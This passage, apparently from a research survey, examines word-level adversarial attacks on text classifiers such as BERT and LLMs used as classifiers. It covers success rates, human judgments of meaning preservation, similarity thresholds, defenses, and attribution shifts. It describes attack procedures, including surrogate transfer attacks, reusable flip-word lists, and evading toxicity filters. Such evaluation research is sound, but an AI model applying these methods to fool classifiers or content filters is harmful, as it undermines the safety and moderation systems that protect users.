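GAversary finds candidate replacements by hiding the original word, estimating a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, and looking up the words nearest to that vector. Because it ignores the original word, it can, like a masked language model, suggest words that fit the context but change the meaning. Singh and colleagues found that it replaced Melbourne with other Australian cities.

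For BERT on film reviews, GAversary lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, and BAE lowered it to 36.5%. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words, against BAE's 13.7%, and used about twice as many queries. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from its genetic search, because GAversary, unlike BAE, places no limits on part of speech or sentence similarity, and an attack with fewer constraints has more ways to succeed. Yoo and colleagues had warned against this kind of comparison. When they gave an older genetic algorithm the same constraints as beam search, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of 15 comparisons and used more queries in 11.

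SEP-Attack, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, keeps the ranking but computes it on other models. This is a transfer-based attack: the attacker develops the edits on surrogate models and only then tries them on the target. To attack BERT, for example, Liu and colleagues used four other classifiers. For a text $x$ with the correct label $y$, they combine the surrogates' confidence into one number,

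$$\delta(x) = \sum_n w_n \left( p_{n,y}(x) - \max_{y' \ne y} p_{n,y'}(x) \right)$$

where $p_{n,y}$ is the probability that surrogate $n$ gives to label $y$, and $w_n$ is that surrogate's weight. A word is important if $\delta$ is low after its deletion. The attack runs with several sets of weights, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, since nobody knows in advance which surrogate resembles the target most.

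Liu and colleagues have limited trust in deletion scores, because removing a word changes the context of all the others. SEP-Attack uses the scores only to draw a random order in which important words tend to come early. It then edits the text beyond the allowed limit, up to a distance of 0.20 from the original when the limit is 0.15. Next it restores original words one at a time, each time choosing the word that leaves $\delta$ lowest, until the text is within the limit. Restoration compares complete sentences, so it avoids the gap that a deletion leaves. It also seems to account for much of the attack's success. When Liu and colleagues reduced the initial limit from 0.20 to 0.175, success against BERT on news fell from 58.8% to 50.2%. Replacing the chosen weights with random ones lowered success by only 1.5 percentage points.

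The attack sends its ten most promising texts to the target. On film reviews it fooled BERT 70.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for TextFooler with a limit of 100 queries. On the longer IMDB reviews the rates were 99.1% and 7.1%, but the query limit makes that comparison unfair. IMDB reviews in Jin and colleagues' data average 215 words, so TextFooler would typically run out of queries before it finished ranking the words. An older transfer-based method that runs TextFooler on surrogates is a fairer comparison because it also had ten queries, and it succeeded 37.4% of the time.

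## How often do the edits flip a label without changing the meaning?

Attack papers usually report how often labels flip, and the rates are high. When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler in 2019, they attacked 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets. The table shows their results for BERT. The success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack.

| Dataset | Mean length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
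|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Older networks fared worse. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB reviews fell from 89.2% to 0% after the attack changed 3.5% of the words. The fake-news classifiers were the most resistant. The attack easily got real articles labeled fake but had much more trouble getting fake articles labeled real.

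Success rates from different papers can have different denominators. The formula in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set, not just by the texts that the target model labels correctly before the attack. By that formula, an attack that flips every correct label of a classifier with 86% accuracy has a success rate of 86%, not 100%.

### Recent attacks and large language models

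Attack papers from 2026 still use BERT as a main target, and their results vary a lot by dataset. Singh and colleagues used GAversary to lower BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 73.2%, a success rate of 23%. The attack changed 12.3% of the words and used 218 queries per text. On short film reviews, its success rate was 77%. BAE's success rates were 14% on news and 57% on film reviews. A news story probably has many words that point to its topic, while the sentiment of a 20-word review can depend on one or two.

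SEP-Attack, which develops its edits on other models and sends only ten texts to the target, flipped 93.0% of BERT's labels on Yelp. When Liu and colleagues tested it on two commercial sentiment services with 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba Cloud and 75.3% against Google Cloud. Training BERT on adversarial examples from HotFlip lowered SEP-Attack's success rate on news from 58.8% to 33.3%, but the rate on IMDB was still 85.4%.

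A large language model can also serve as a classifier without any training for the task. In the arrangement that *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes, the model receives an instruction and a text and writes its answer in words, which a further step maps to a label. An attacker who sees only the written answer has no probabilities to rank words with, so TextFooler would not work in its usual form. SEP-Attack avoids this problem because it gets its probabilities from the surrogates. Liu and colleagues ran it on three language models, with these results:

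| Target | AG News accuracy | AG News success rate | Yelp accuracy | Yelp success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% | 58.8% | 97.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 95.0% | 64.4% |

The attack succeeded less often against the language models than against BERT, by 17 to 29 percentage points, but it still often succeeded. Part of the gap may come from the surrogates, because two of them, ALBERT and RoBERTa, are closely related to BERT. Edits that flip their labels may therefore flip BERT's more easily than GPT-3.5's. An attack that could learn from the language models' own outputs might do better. The language models' advantage on news is also smaller than the success rates suggest, because they made more mistakes before the attack. After it, about 38% of BERT's labels would still be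 correct, compared with 44% for Mistral, 50% for Llama and 56% for GPT-3.5. All three language models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

### Flips from a single word

Many label flips need only one edit. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, ran three existing attacks on BERT and measured the share of successful examples in which only one word had changed. That share was 17.0% on AG News and 49.2% on short film reviews for TextFooler, and 38.6% and 66.2% for CLARE, which uses a masked language model to replace, insert or merge words. Some words repeatedly caused flips. Inserting "online" into business stories, for example, made the classifier label them as technology.

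Xu and colleagues then measured how many texts each word can flip. They define the flip capability of a word $w$ as

$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{number of texts in } D^+ \text{ that } w \text{ can flip}}{|D^+|}$$

where $D^+$ is the set of texts that the classifier labels correctly. A word can flip a text if the label changes when the word takes the place of some other word, at whichever position works best. Computing this exactly means trying about 30,000 vocabulary words at every position, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 for the film reviews. The average word could flip 9.1% of the news texts and 16.2% of the reviews. The top 0.1% of words could flip as many as 38.7% and 49.4%.

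These numbers do not yet show that BERT is making mistakes, because $\kappa$ does not measure meaning or fluency. In the toy model from the first section, replacing "clever" with any word whose weight is below 1.3, such as "table", changes the label of "A clever film with a dull ending" to negative. Using "table" removes the sentence's only praise, so the negative label is correct.

Xu and colleagues built an attack called SP-Attack, which tries the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$ at every position in a text. Among the edits that flip the label, it picks the one with the best combination of sentence similarity and fluency. The flip counts as a success only if the Universal Sentence Encoder scores the two texts' similarity above 0.8. Against BERT, the attack succeeded 82.7% of the time on AG News, 93.5% on short film reviews, 82.1% on another set of film-review sentences and 92.1% on hate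 speech. Finding the 50 words requires access to the classifier's gradients, but Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and share it with people who lack that access.

### What readers think of the substitutions

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people whether the individual word changes made by adversarial attacks preserved meaning. They trained BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, then ran four attacks on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. From each attack they took 100 pairs of an original word and its replacement to show alone, and another 100 to show in an 11-word window of the text. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).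 Ten workers rated each pair shown alone, and five rated each pair shown in context.

| Attack | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp | Mean rating in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree", so even TextFooler's substitutions mostly failed a lenient test. PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, had a mean rating of 3.83 without context and 2.70 with it. Hauser and colleagues conclude that its synonyms often relate to a sense of the original word that doesn't fit the sentence.

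Most attacks change several words per text. To get from single substitutions to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid if every substitution in it has a mean rating of at least 5. They estimate the share of successful attacks that are valid as

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of substitutions that pass. With TextFooler's $q$ of about 0.24, a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two changes 5.8%, and a text with three 1.4%. The overall estimate is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is the source of the claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

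Nobody rated whole texts in this study, so the claim depends on the formula, which treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they are not, but argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably even lower, because readers become less tolerant as the number of changes grows and because most of the attacks choose their last substitution for similarity. However, the formula underestimates that share if good substitutions cluster in certain texts. Suppose that $q$ is 0.48 in half of the texts and 0 in the rest. The average is still 0.24, but 11.5% of texts with two changes are valid instead of 5.8%. The 96% to 99% is therefore a rough estimate, but the low ratings of the substitutions do not depend on the formula.

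Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 5 whether edits preserved the meaning of whole texts. Ten people rated each pair of original and edited texts, shown side by side with the differences highlighted. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a genetic algorithm 2.70, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". These results are less harsh than the 96% to 99% figure, although an average does not show how many texts reached 4. For half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original. When workers judged whether a short film review was real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

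Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings for TextFooler. Their two judges compared 100 edited film reviews with the originals and rated each pair similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), for an average of 0.91. The edits targeted an LSTM instead of BERT, but the wording of the question probably explains more of the difference. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Instructions can matter even when the question is about meaning. In Hauser and colleagues' first test run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a note with an example, and control pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to catch careless workers.

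### Why similarity measures pass bad edits

Most of these attacks do check the similarity of sentence vectors. But a sentence vector summarizes the whole text, so one changed word moves it very little. Suppose an encoder simply averaged the word vectors, and that these all had the same length and were at right angles to each other. Replacing $k$ of $n$ words with unrelated ones would then give a similarity of

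$$\cos(x, x') = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

One unrelated word would leave the similarity at 0.95 in a 20-word review and at 0.995 in a 215-word review. TextFooler's threshold is equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.878, which would allow two unrelated words in the short review and 26 in the long one.

Real encoders are more sophisticated, but Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Across their classification experiments, the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in sentence similarity. They took this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. It also suggests that the similarity score mostly reflects how many words changed, and much less how good the replacements were. Human ratings are consistent with this, since BAE has the strictest similarity threshold (0.936) of the four attacks Hauser and colleagues examined, but its substitutions were rated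 worst.

The other part of the explanation is that antonyms occur in similar contexts, so masked language models propose them and sentence encoders place the results close together. The same is true of names, dates and other words that are alike in use but not in meaning. The papers contain many examples:

| Attack | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | hardly memorable | just memorable |
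| TextFooler | a story powerful enough | a story pompous enough |
| TextFooler | beautifully articulated portrayals | terribly jointed portrayals |
| BAE | sorrow … and tears | humor … and greed |
| A2T | legislation passed Wednesday | legislation passed Thursday |
| GAversary | figures from the real-life story | numerals from the real-life story |

The first three examples come from Morris and colleagues and the rest from Singh and colleagues. Changing "hardly" to "just" removes a negation, and BERT's label went from negative at 83.9% to positive at 99.8%. A2T ranks words by gradient and draws its replacements from counter-fitted vectors. In the A2T example, the edited story is on the same topic but has a wrong date. "Numerals" is a synonym of "figures" in a sense that the sentence does not use. BAE's edited texts had an average sentence similarity of 0.85 on film reviews and 0.92 to 0.93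 on news.

Two other papers support the automatic measures. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that its semantic similarity score generally agreed with human ratings, while BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, did worse. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) found that Universal Sentence Encoder scores matched crowdworkers' judgments of three attacks. But both papers compared attacks with one another, and a score that ranks attacks correctly on average can still pass many bad edits. Hauser and colleagues also found that substitutions with higher word and sentence similarity were more likely to satisfy readers. The measures therefore carry information about meaning, but how well an attack preserves meaning depends heavily on where it sets its thresholds.

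### What happens when the thresholds rise

TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version of the text with the previous version rather than the original, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one. Hauser and colleagues fixed this and then raised the thresholds. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against BERT.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
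|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, to the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, to the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, to the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, to the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, to the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Removing TextFooler's original similarity check raised the success rate by at most four points. Comparing each edited text with the original text at the same nominal threshold cut the rate by 60 points on news and 41 on Yelp. Much of TextFooler's reported success therefore comes from edited texts that would have failed its similarity threshold if it had compared them with the original text.

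Morris and colleagues based their thresholds on human ratings. Workers rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and the researchers set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. They then generated examples with minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where raters on average agreed that the meaning was the same. The 0.98 threshold is not comparable with the sentence thresholds in the table because it uses a different encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity. With the 0.9 and 0.98 thresholds and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews. The average meaning rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and workers spotted altered reviews only 58.8% of the time.

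The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in success rate. Without it, the rate on the three review datasets rose back to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the sentence threshold gave rates of 23% to 45%, and removing only the grammar checker raised the rate by at most about one percentage point. A more thorough search did not make up for the replacements that the constraints ruled out. Under the strict constraints, a genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of short film reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, and used 4,432 queries per text instead of 27.

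Some of the surviving edits seem to preserve the meaning. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's label, though the advice is the same and the plural makes the sentence no more or less favorable. Others are less convincing, such as one that changed "clever bits" to "clever traits" in a review that BERT had labeled negative with only 60.8% confidence.

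The strict thresholds probably also exclude good edits. Hauser and colleagues object that a threshold set where people agree on average excludes all the substitutions below it that readers would have accepted. The 5% to 14% success rate therefore applies under one set of rules, and the rate for all meaning-preserving edits could be higher. Even so, TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples* recommends that researchers use thresholds based on human ratings.

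### A defense that brings success below 5%

Hauser and colleagues also tested whether a simple defense could stop the attacks. During training, the defense uses gradients to find the most important words in each text, replaces them with neighbors in the counter-fitted vector space, and trains the classifier on the altered copies alongside the originals. When the classifier is in use, a post-processing step makes eight versions of each incoming text, randomly replacing 40% of the words other than stop words with such neighbors. It then adds up the logits for the eight versions and picks the label with the highest total. This is meant to work because a flip often depends on a few particular words, which random replacement is likely to disturb.

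The training step alone reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. Adding post-processing reduced it further, to 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp. Accuracy on unedited texts fell by less than one percentage point. Post-processing alone was less effective and lowered accuracy on AG News from 94.6% to 87.9%.

The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also ended up below 5%, but they had started much lower than in the earlier comparison because all attacks in this test had to choose replacements with a word similarity above 0.5. That restriction alone had reduced BERT-Attack's success on news from 79.4% to 20.7%, and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%, so the defense had few successful attacks left to prevent.

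A larger limitation is that the attacks searched for flips against the trained classifier alone, and the post-processing step was applied only afterwards. A real attacker would query the whole system and could keep looking for edits that survive the random replacements. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the random changes would make word rankings unreliable, but they did not test it. The defense also undoes flips whether or not the edit preserved the meaning, so its success does not show that the edits changed the meaning.

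### When the label still holds but the meaning does not

For many purposes, whether the original label is still right matters more than whether the edited text means exactly the same thing. Someone trying to get an insult past a toxicity filter does not need a perfect synonym, as long as the text still reads naturally and still insults. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that, more generally, the right constraints depend on what the attacker wants. The attacks look considerably stronger when judged by whether the original label still applies.

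*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared the edits of 43 crowdworkers with those of four attacks on the same 170 IMDB reviews. Other people rated the sentiment of each edited review from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked whether the average fell on the same side of 3 as the original label. Xu and colleagues asked raters directly whether the edited text kept its label. The table's last column multiplies the success rate by the share of flips that kept the label. This is approximate because it assumes the rated texts are typical of all the flips.

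| Attack | Dataset and target | Success rate | Flips that keep the label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | IMDB, RoBERTa | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | IMDB, RoBERTa | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | IMDB, RoBERTa | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic algorithm | IMDB, RoBERTa | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| People | IMDB, RoBERTa | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| SP-Attack | Short film reviews, BERT | 93.5% | 93% | 87% |
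| CLARE | Short film reviews, BERT | 90.0% | 83% | 75% |
| TextFooler | Short film reviews, BERT | 72.4% | 69% | 50% |
| SP-Attack | AG News, BERT | 82.7% | 87% | 72% |
| CLARE | AG News, BERT | 84.4% | 82% | 69% |
| TextFooler | AG News, BERT | 65.2% | 80% | 52% |

Text length helps explain why TextFooler does so well on IMDB. In a long review, an edit can reverse or garble one sentence without changing the overall verdict. One negative review called a film "one of the dullest movies" its writer had seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", SememePSO changed it to "deepest", and RoBERTa labeled both versions positive. Those labels were wrong, since human raters gave both versions the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative.

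SP-Attack's success also depends on the difference between preserving a text's meaning and preserving its correct label. It uses the same 50 replacement words for every text, so most of them cannot be synonyms of the words they replace. Raters gave its edits an average similarity of 3.47 out of 5 on news and 4.02 on short film reviews, but still mostly assigned the original label. If swapping in "online" makes the classifier, but not a reader, relabel a business story as technology, the classifier has made a mistake, even though the sentence's meaning has changed slightly.

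People kept the sentiment less often than the algorithms did, although they were told to preserve the meaning. Without that instruction, they flipped 86% of the labels instead of 49%. The most direct way to make a classifier call a negative review positive is to make the review more positive, and the workers could see how the classifier responded after each change. The ratings of failed attempts support this explanation, since human edits kept the sentiment 90% of the time when they did not flip the label and 58% when they did. The figures were 97% and 82% for BAE, and 98% and 86% for the genetic algorithm. Searching for label flips therefore tends to select edits that changed the sentiment, so checking a random sample of both successful and failed edits would overstate how many of the successful ones preserve it.

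How much an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label depends on the task. A text can keep its topic label despite a wrong date or a nonsensical noun, but much smaller changes in meaning can alter the correct label when the task is to compare two sentences. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy on TextFooler's edited texts dropped to 71.5% on a dataset of question pairs, where a substitution such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer" can change what a question asks. Jin and colleagues give a similar case. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat who is running, but if an attack replaces "kid" with "girl", the new sentence no longer follows, and a classifier is right to change its label.

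## How do importance scores move when the label flips?

In the toy example, TextFooler flipped the label by replacing "clever", which has a weight of +2.0, with "ingenious", which has a weight of +0.3. "Dull" and "ending" kept their weights of −1.2 and −0.1, so "dull" now has the largest weight in magnitude. The importance shift, meaning the score after the edit minus the score before it, is −1.7 for the edited word and 0 for every other word.

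In any linear model, only the edited word's score moves, as long as the scores refer to the total. Scores that refer to the probability move for the other words too:

| Score | clever, then ingenious | dull | ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, before | 2.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Weight, after | 0.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Deletion score, before | 0.454 | −0.202 | −0.022 |
| Deletion score, after | 0.055 | −0.281 | −0.020 |

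The deletion score of "dull" grows by almost 40%. Removing the word still adds 1.2 to the total, but it now takes the total from −1.0 to 0.2 instead of from 0.7 to 1.9. The curve that turns totals into probabilities is steeper in that range, so the same increase changes the probability more.

### Why unedited words move in a transformer

BERT and most other current classifiers are transformers, networks built from layers of attention. The attention weights over the tokens of a text sum to 1, so a replacement that attracts less weight than the original word leaves more for all the others. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, describe this with a simplified model that gives each token two numbers. The value $v_i$ is the token's effect when it stands alone, and the importance $s_i$ determines how strongly it competes with other tokens:

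$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

$F$ plays the same role as the total in the toy model, so the label is positive if $F$ is above 0.

Suppose "clever" has a value of +2 and $e^s = 4$, and "dull" has a value of −3 and $e^s = 2$. The remaining words each have a value of 0, and their $e^s$ terms add up to 2. "Clever" then gets half of the weight and "dull" a quarter, so $F = 1.0 - 0.75 = 0.25$. If an edit replaces "clever" with a word that has the same value but an $e^s$ of 1, the new word gets a fifth of the weight and "dull" gets two fifths, so $F = 0.4 - 1.2 = -0.8$ and the label flips. The contribution of "dull" has changed from −0.75 to −1.2, although its value and $e^s$ are the same as before.

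Leemann and colleagues also prove that a transformer cannot add up fixed word weights, except in trivial cases such as a constant output. Attention computes a weighted average, and the average of several identical vectors is the same vector. A text that repeats "perfect" five times therefore gets the same output as "perfect" alone, whereas in an additive model each copy would raise the total. The proof leaves out the word-order information that real transformers receive, so they also trained ordinary transformers on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. The outputs still stayed almost constant when "perfect" was repeated.

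Even when the sum of word scores from LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients describes one text fairly well, the scores may not hold for a text that differs by one word. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text, their model, which gives each word two numbers, predicted the classifier's new output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. It is therefore normal for the scores of unedited words to change when the classifier is a transformer, and the change can reflect what the classifier computes. With LIME, random sampling also causes some of the change.

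### How to measure a shift

To compare two lists of scores, an analyst must first decide which entries correspond. If an attack replaces one word with another, such as "ingenious" with "clever", the analyst can match the two by position. Some entries have no match when the attack inserts words or when the tokenizer splits a replacement differently from the original. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, avoid the problem by allowing only replacements. Manna and Sett use a version of Kendall's rank correlation that handles ties and missing entries.

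In its basic form, Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of words and checks whether the higher-scoring word is the same in both lists. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in the opposite order,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Manna and Sett convert this into a distance with a formula they take from Ivankay and colleagues, who used it with Pearson's correlation to study edits that leave the label unchanged:

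$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau = 1 - 2d$$

A distance of 0 means the two rankings are identical, 0.5 means they are unrelated, and 1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. Values between 0.5 and 1 indicate a partly reversed ranking. If there are no ties, $d$ also equals $D/(C+D)$, the share of word pairs that changed order. The conversion also works for averages because the formula is linear.

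Other measures look only at which words come out on top. The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of different words they contain together. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top word, then the top two, the top three and so on:

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p) \sum_{k=1}^{K} p^{\,k-1} \, \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

Here $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the top $k$ words of the two lists, and $p$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $k$ grows. With $p = 0.5$, the first comparison has a weight of 0.5 and the second 0.25. With $p = 0.9$, the first two weights are 0.1 and 0.09, so lower ranks matter more than they do with $p = 0.5$.

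In the toy example, the two approaches give opposite results. The signed order of the three weighted words is the same before and after the edit ("clever" or "ingenious", then "ending", then "dull"), so $\tau = 1$ and $d = 0$. But the word with the largest absolute score changes from "clever" to "dull", so the top-word overlap is zero. A distance based on signed ranks can therefore miss the change that flipped the label.

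Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, show how much the choice matters with a description of medical symptoms. They changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked", and compared the LIME scores before and after:

| Measure | What it compares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall, as they define it | Whether the same word stands at each rank | 0.10 |
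| Spearman's footrule | How many ranks each word has moved | 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | Which words both lists contain | 0.72 |
| RBO with $p = 0.5$ | Overlap at the top, mainly the first few words | 0.75 |
| Weighted Jaccard index | The same as Jaccard, with more weight on high scores | 0.90 |

The result of 0.10 is not comparable with a standard Kendall correlation, because the formula that Burger and colleagues print under Kendall's name counts the ranks at which the two lists hold different words. If one word drops out near the top, every word below it moves up a rank and counts as a mismatch. All the measures in the table also treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated words, and Burger and colleagues propose giving partial credit for synonyms.

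Researchers disagree about which measure of ranking similarity is best. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compares several and concludes that only RBO meets all its requirements, partly because the others returned a similarity of zero for more than half of 50,000 shuffled rankings. Manna and Sett reject RBO because someone has to choose $p$, which represents how far down the list a person is likely to read. They argue that a test of whether scores match what a model computes should not depend on such a choice.

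### The largest set of averages

Manna and Sett measured importance shifts across many label flips. They reason that if a model gives two similar texts different labels, it must have processed them differently, so an attribution method that reflects the model should give them different scores. They call the average distance between the scores "adversarial sensitivity" and treat a high value as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness.

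They fine-tuned BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and the topic of news stories (AG News), and to detect hate speech on Twitter. They then tried to flip the labels with three attacks. The word-level attack follows TextFooler, the character-level attack misspells words, and the third changes names, places and numbers. They counted a flip only if the model gave the new label a probability of at least 70%. For each pair of original and edited texts, they computed importance scores with six methods from *ferret*, an open-source library by Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022).

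The table shows the average distances for the word-level attack.

| Method | SST-2, DistilBERT | SST-2, BERT | AG News, DistilBERT | AG News, BERT | Twitter, DistilBERT | Twitter, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Gradient × input | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
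| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

For DistilBERT on SST-2, LIME's distance of 0.77 corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 2 × 0.77 = −0.54, and the gradient's 0.18 corresponds to 0.64. LIME's ranking of the words therefore largely reversed when the label flipped, while the gradient's ranking stayed mostly the same.

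The character-level attack gave similar results, with distances of 0.72 for LIME and 0.20 for the gradient on the same model and task. The attack on names and numbers produced the widest gap, with 0.81 for LIME and 0.07 for the gradient, but it flipped very few labels. Manna and Sett report an accuracy of 99.62% after this attack and 91.50% without an attack, so the two figures must refer to different sets of texts. The first probably covers only texts that the model originally labeled correctly, in which case the attack flipped about four in a thousand. The Twitter results have a different weakness, because the two classifiers were right only 51.7% and 54.3% of the time before any attack, which is little better than guessing between two labels.

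The table's two Integrated Gradients rows describe very different methods. In ferret's source code, the version called "Integrated Gradients" averages the gradients along the path from the baseline but does not multiply them by $x_i - x'_i$. The version labeled "× input" does, and is the standard method. Without the multiplication, the sum of a token's components measures how the output would respond if every number in its embedding rose by the same tiny amount, which does not correspond to any change of word. It is therefore unsurprising that this version's distances all lie between 0.50 and 0.58, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

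This points to a problem with the test. A method that assigned scores at random would have an average correlation of 0 and a distance of 0.5, so it would beat the plain gradient, whose distances range from 0.04 to 0.34, in every comparison. Manna and Sett say that the test can only reject methods, not confirm them, but even when used that way it would reject the gradient before it rejected random scores.

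The gradient ranks higher on erasure tests, which Manna and Sett also ran. These tests remove the highest-scoring words, or keep only those, and measure how much the probability falls. For BERT on SST-2, the gradient came fourth of the six methods in a combined ranking based on these tests, ahead of gradient × input. In the combined ranking for adversarial sensitivity, it came last and the standard Integrated Gradients came first.

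### What switching the explained label does

The methods with the largest distances also produce signed scores. The gradient scores in ferret are unsigned because the library takes the absolute value of each component before adding them up. In an example by Attanasio and colleagues, every gradient score for the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" is positive, while LIME gives some words positive scores and others negative ones.

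In a two-label task, explaining the predicted label each time reverses all the signs when the prediction flips. The weights of the toy model show how much this can matter:

| Label explained | Scores before (clever, dull, ending) | Scores after (ingenious, dull, ending) | $\tau$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" both times | 2.0, −1.2, −0.1 | 0.3, −1.2, −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| The predicted label each time | 2.0, −1.2, −0.1 | −0.3, 1.2, 0.1 | −1 | 1 |
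| Either, without signs | 2.0, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

All three rows use the same model and edit. With signed scores, the distance is 0 or 1 depending only on which label the scores explain, while unsigned scores give 0.33 for either label.

Manna and Sett do not report which label they explained. They define an importance score as a word's importance for the prediction $f(x)$, which suggests that they explained the predicted label, positive for one text and negative for the other. However, they ran the ferret library with its default settings, and according to its documentation, the function for explaining a text uses label 1 unless the user chooses another. In SST-2, label 1 is "positive", so with the defaults both explanations would be for "positive". The setting is easy to overlook. The first code example by Attanasio and colleagues explains "You look stunning!" for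 label 1, which is "neutral" in the example's three-label sentiment model.

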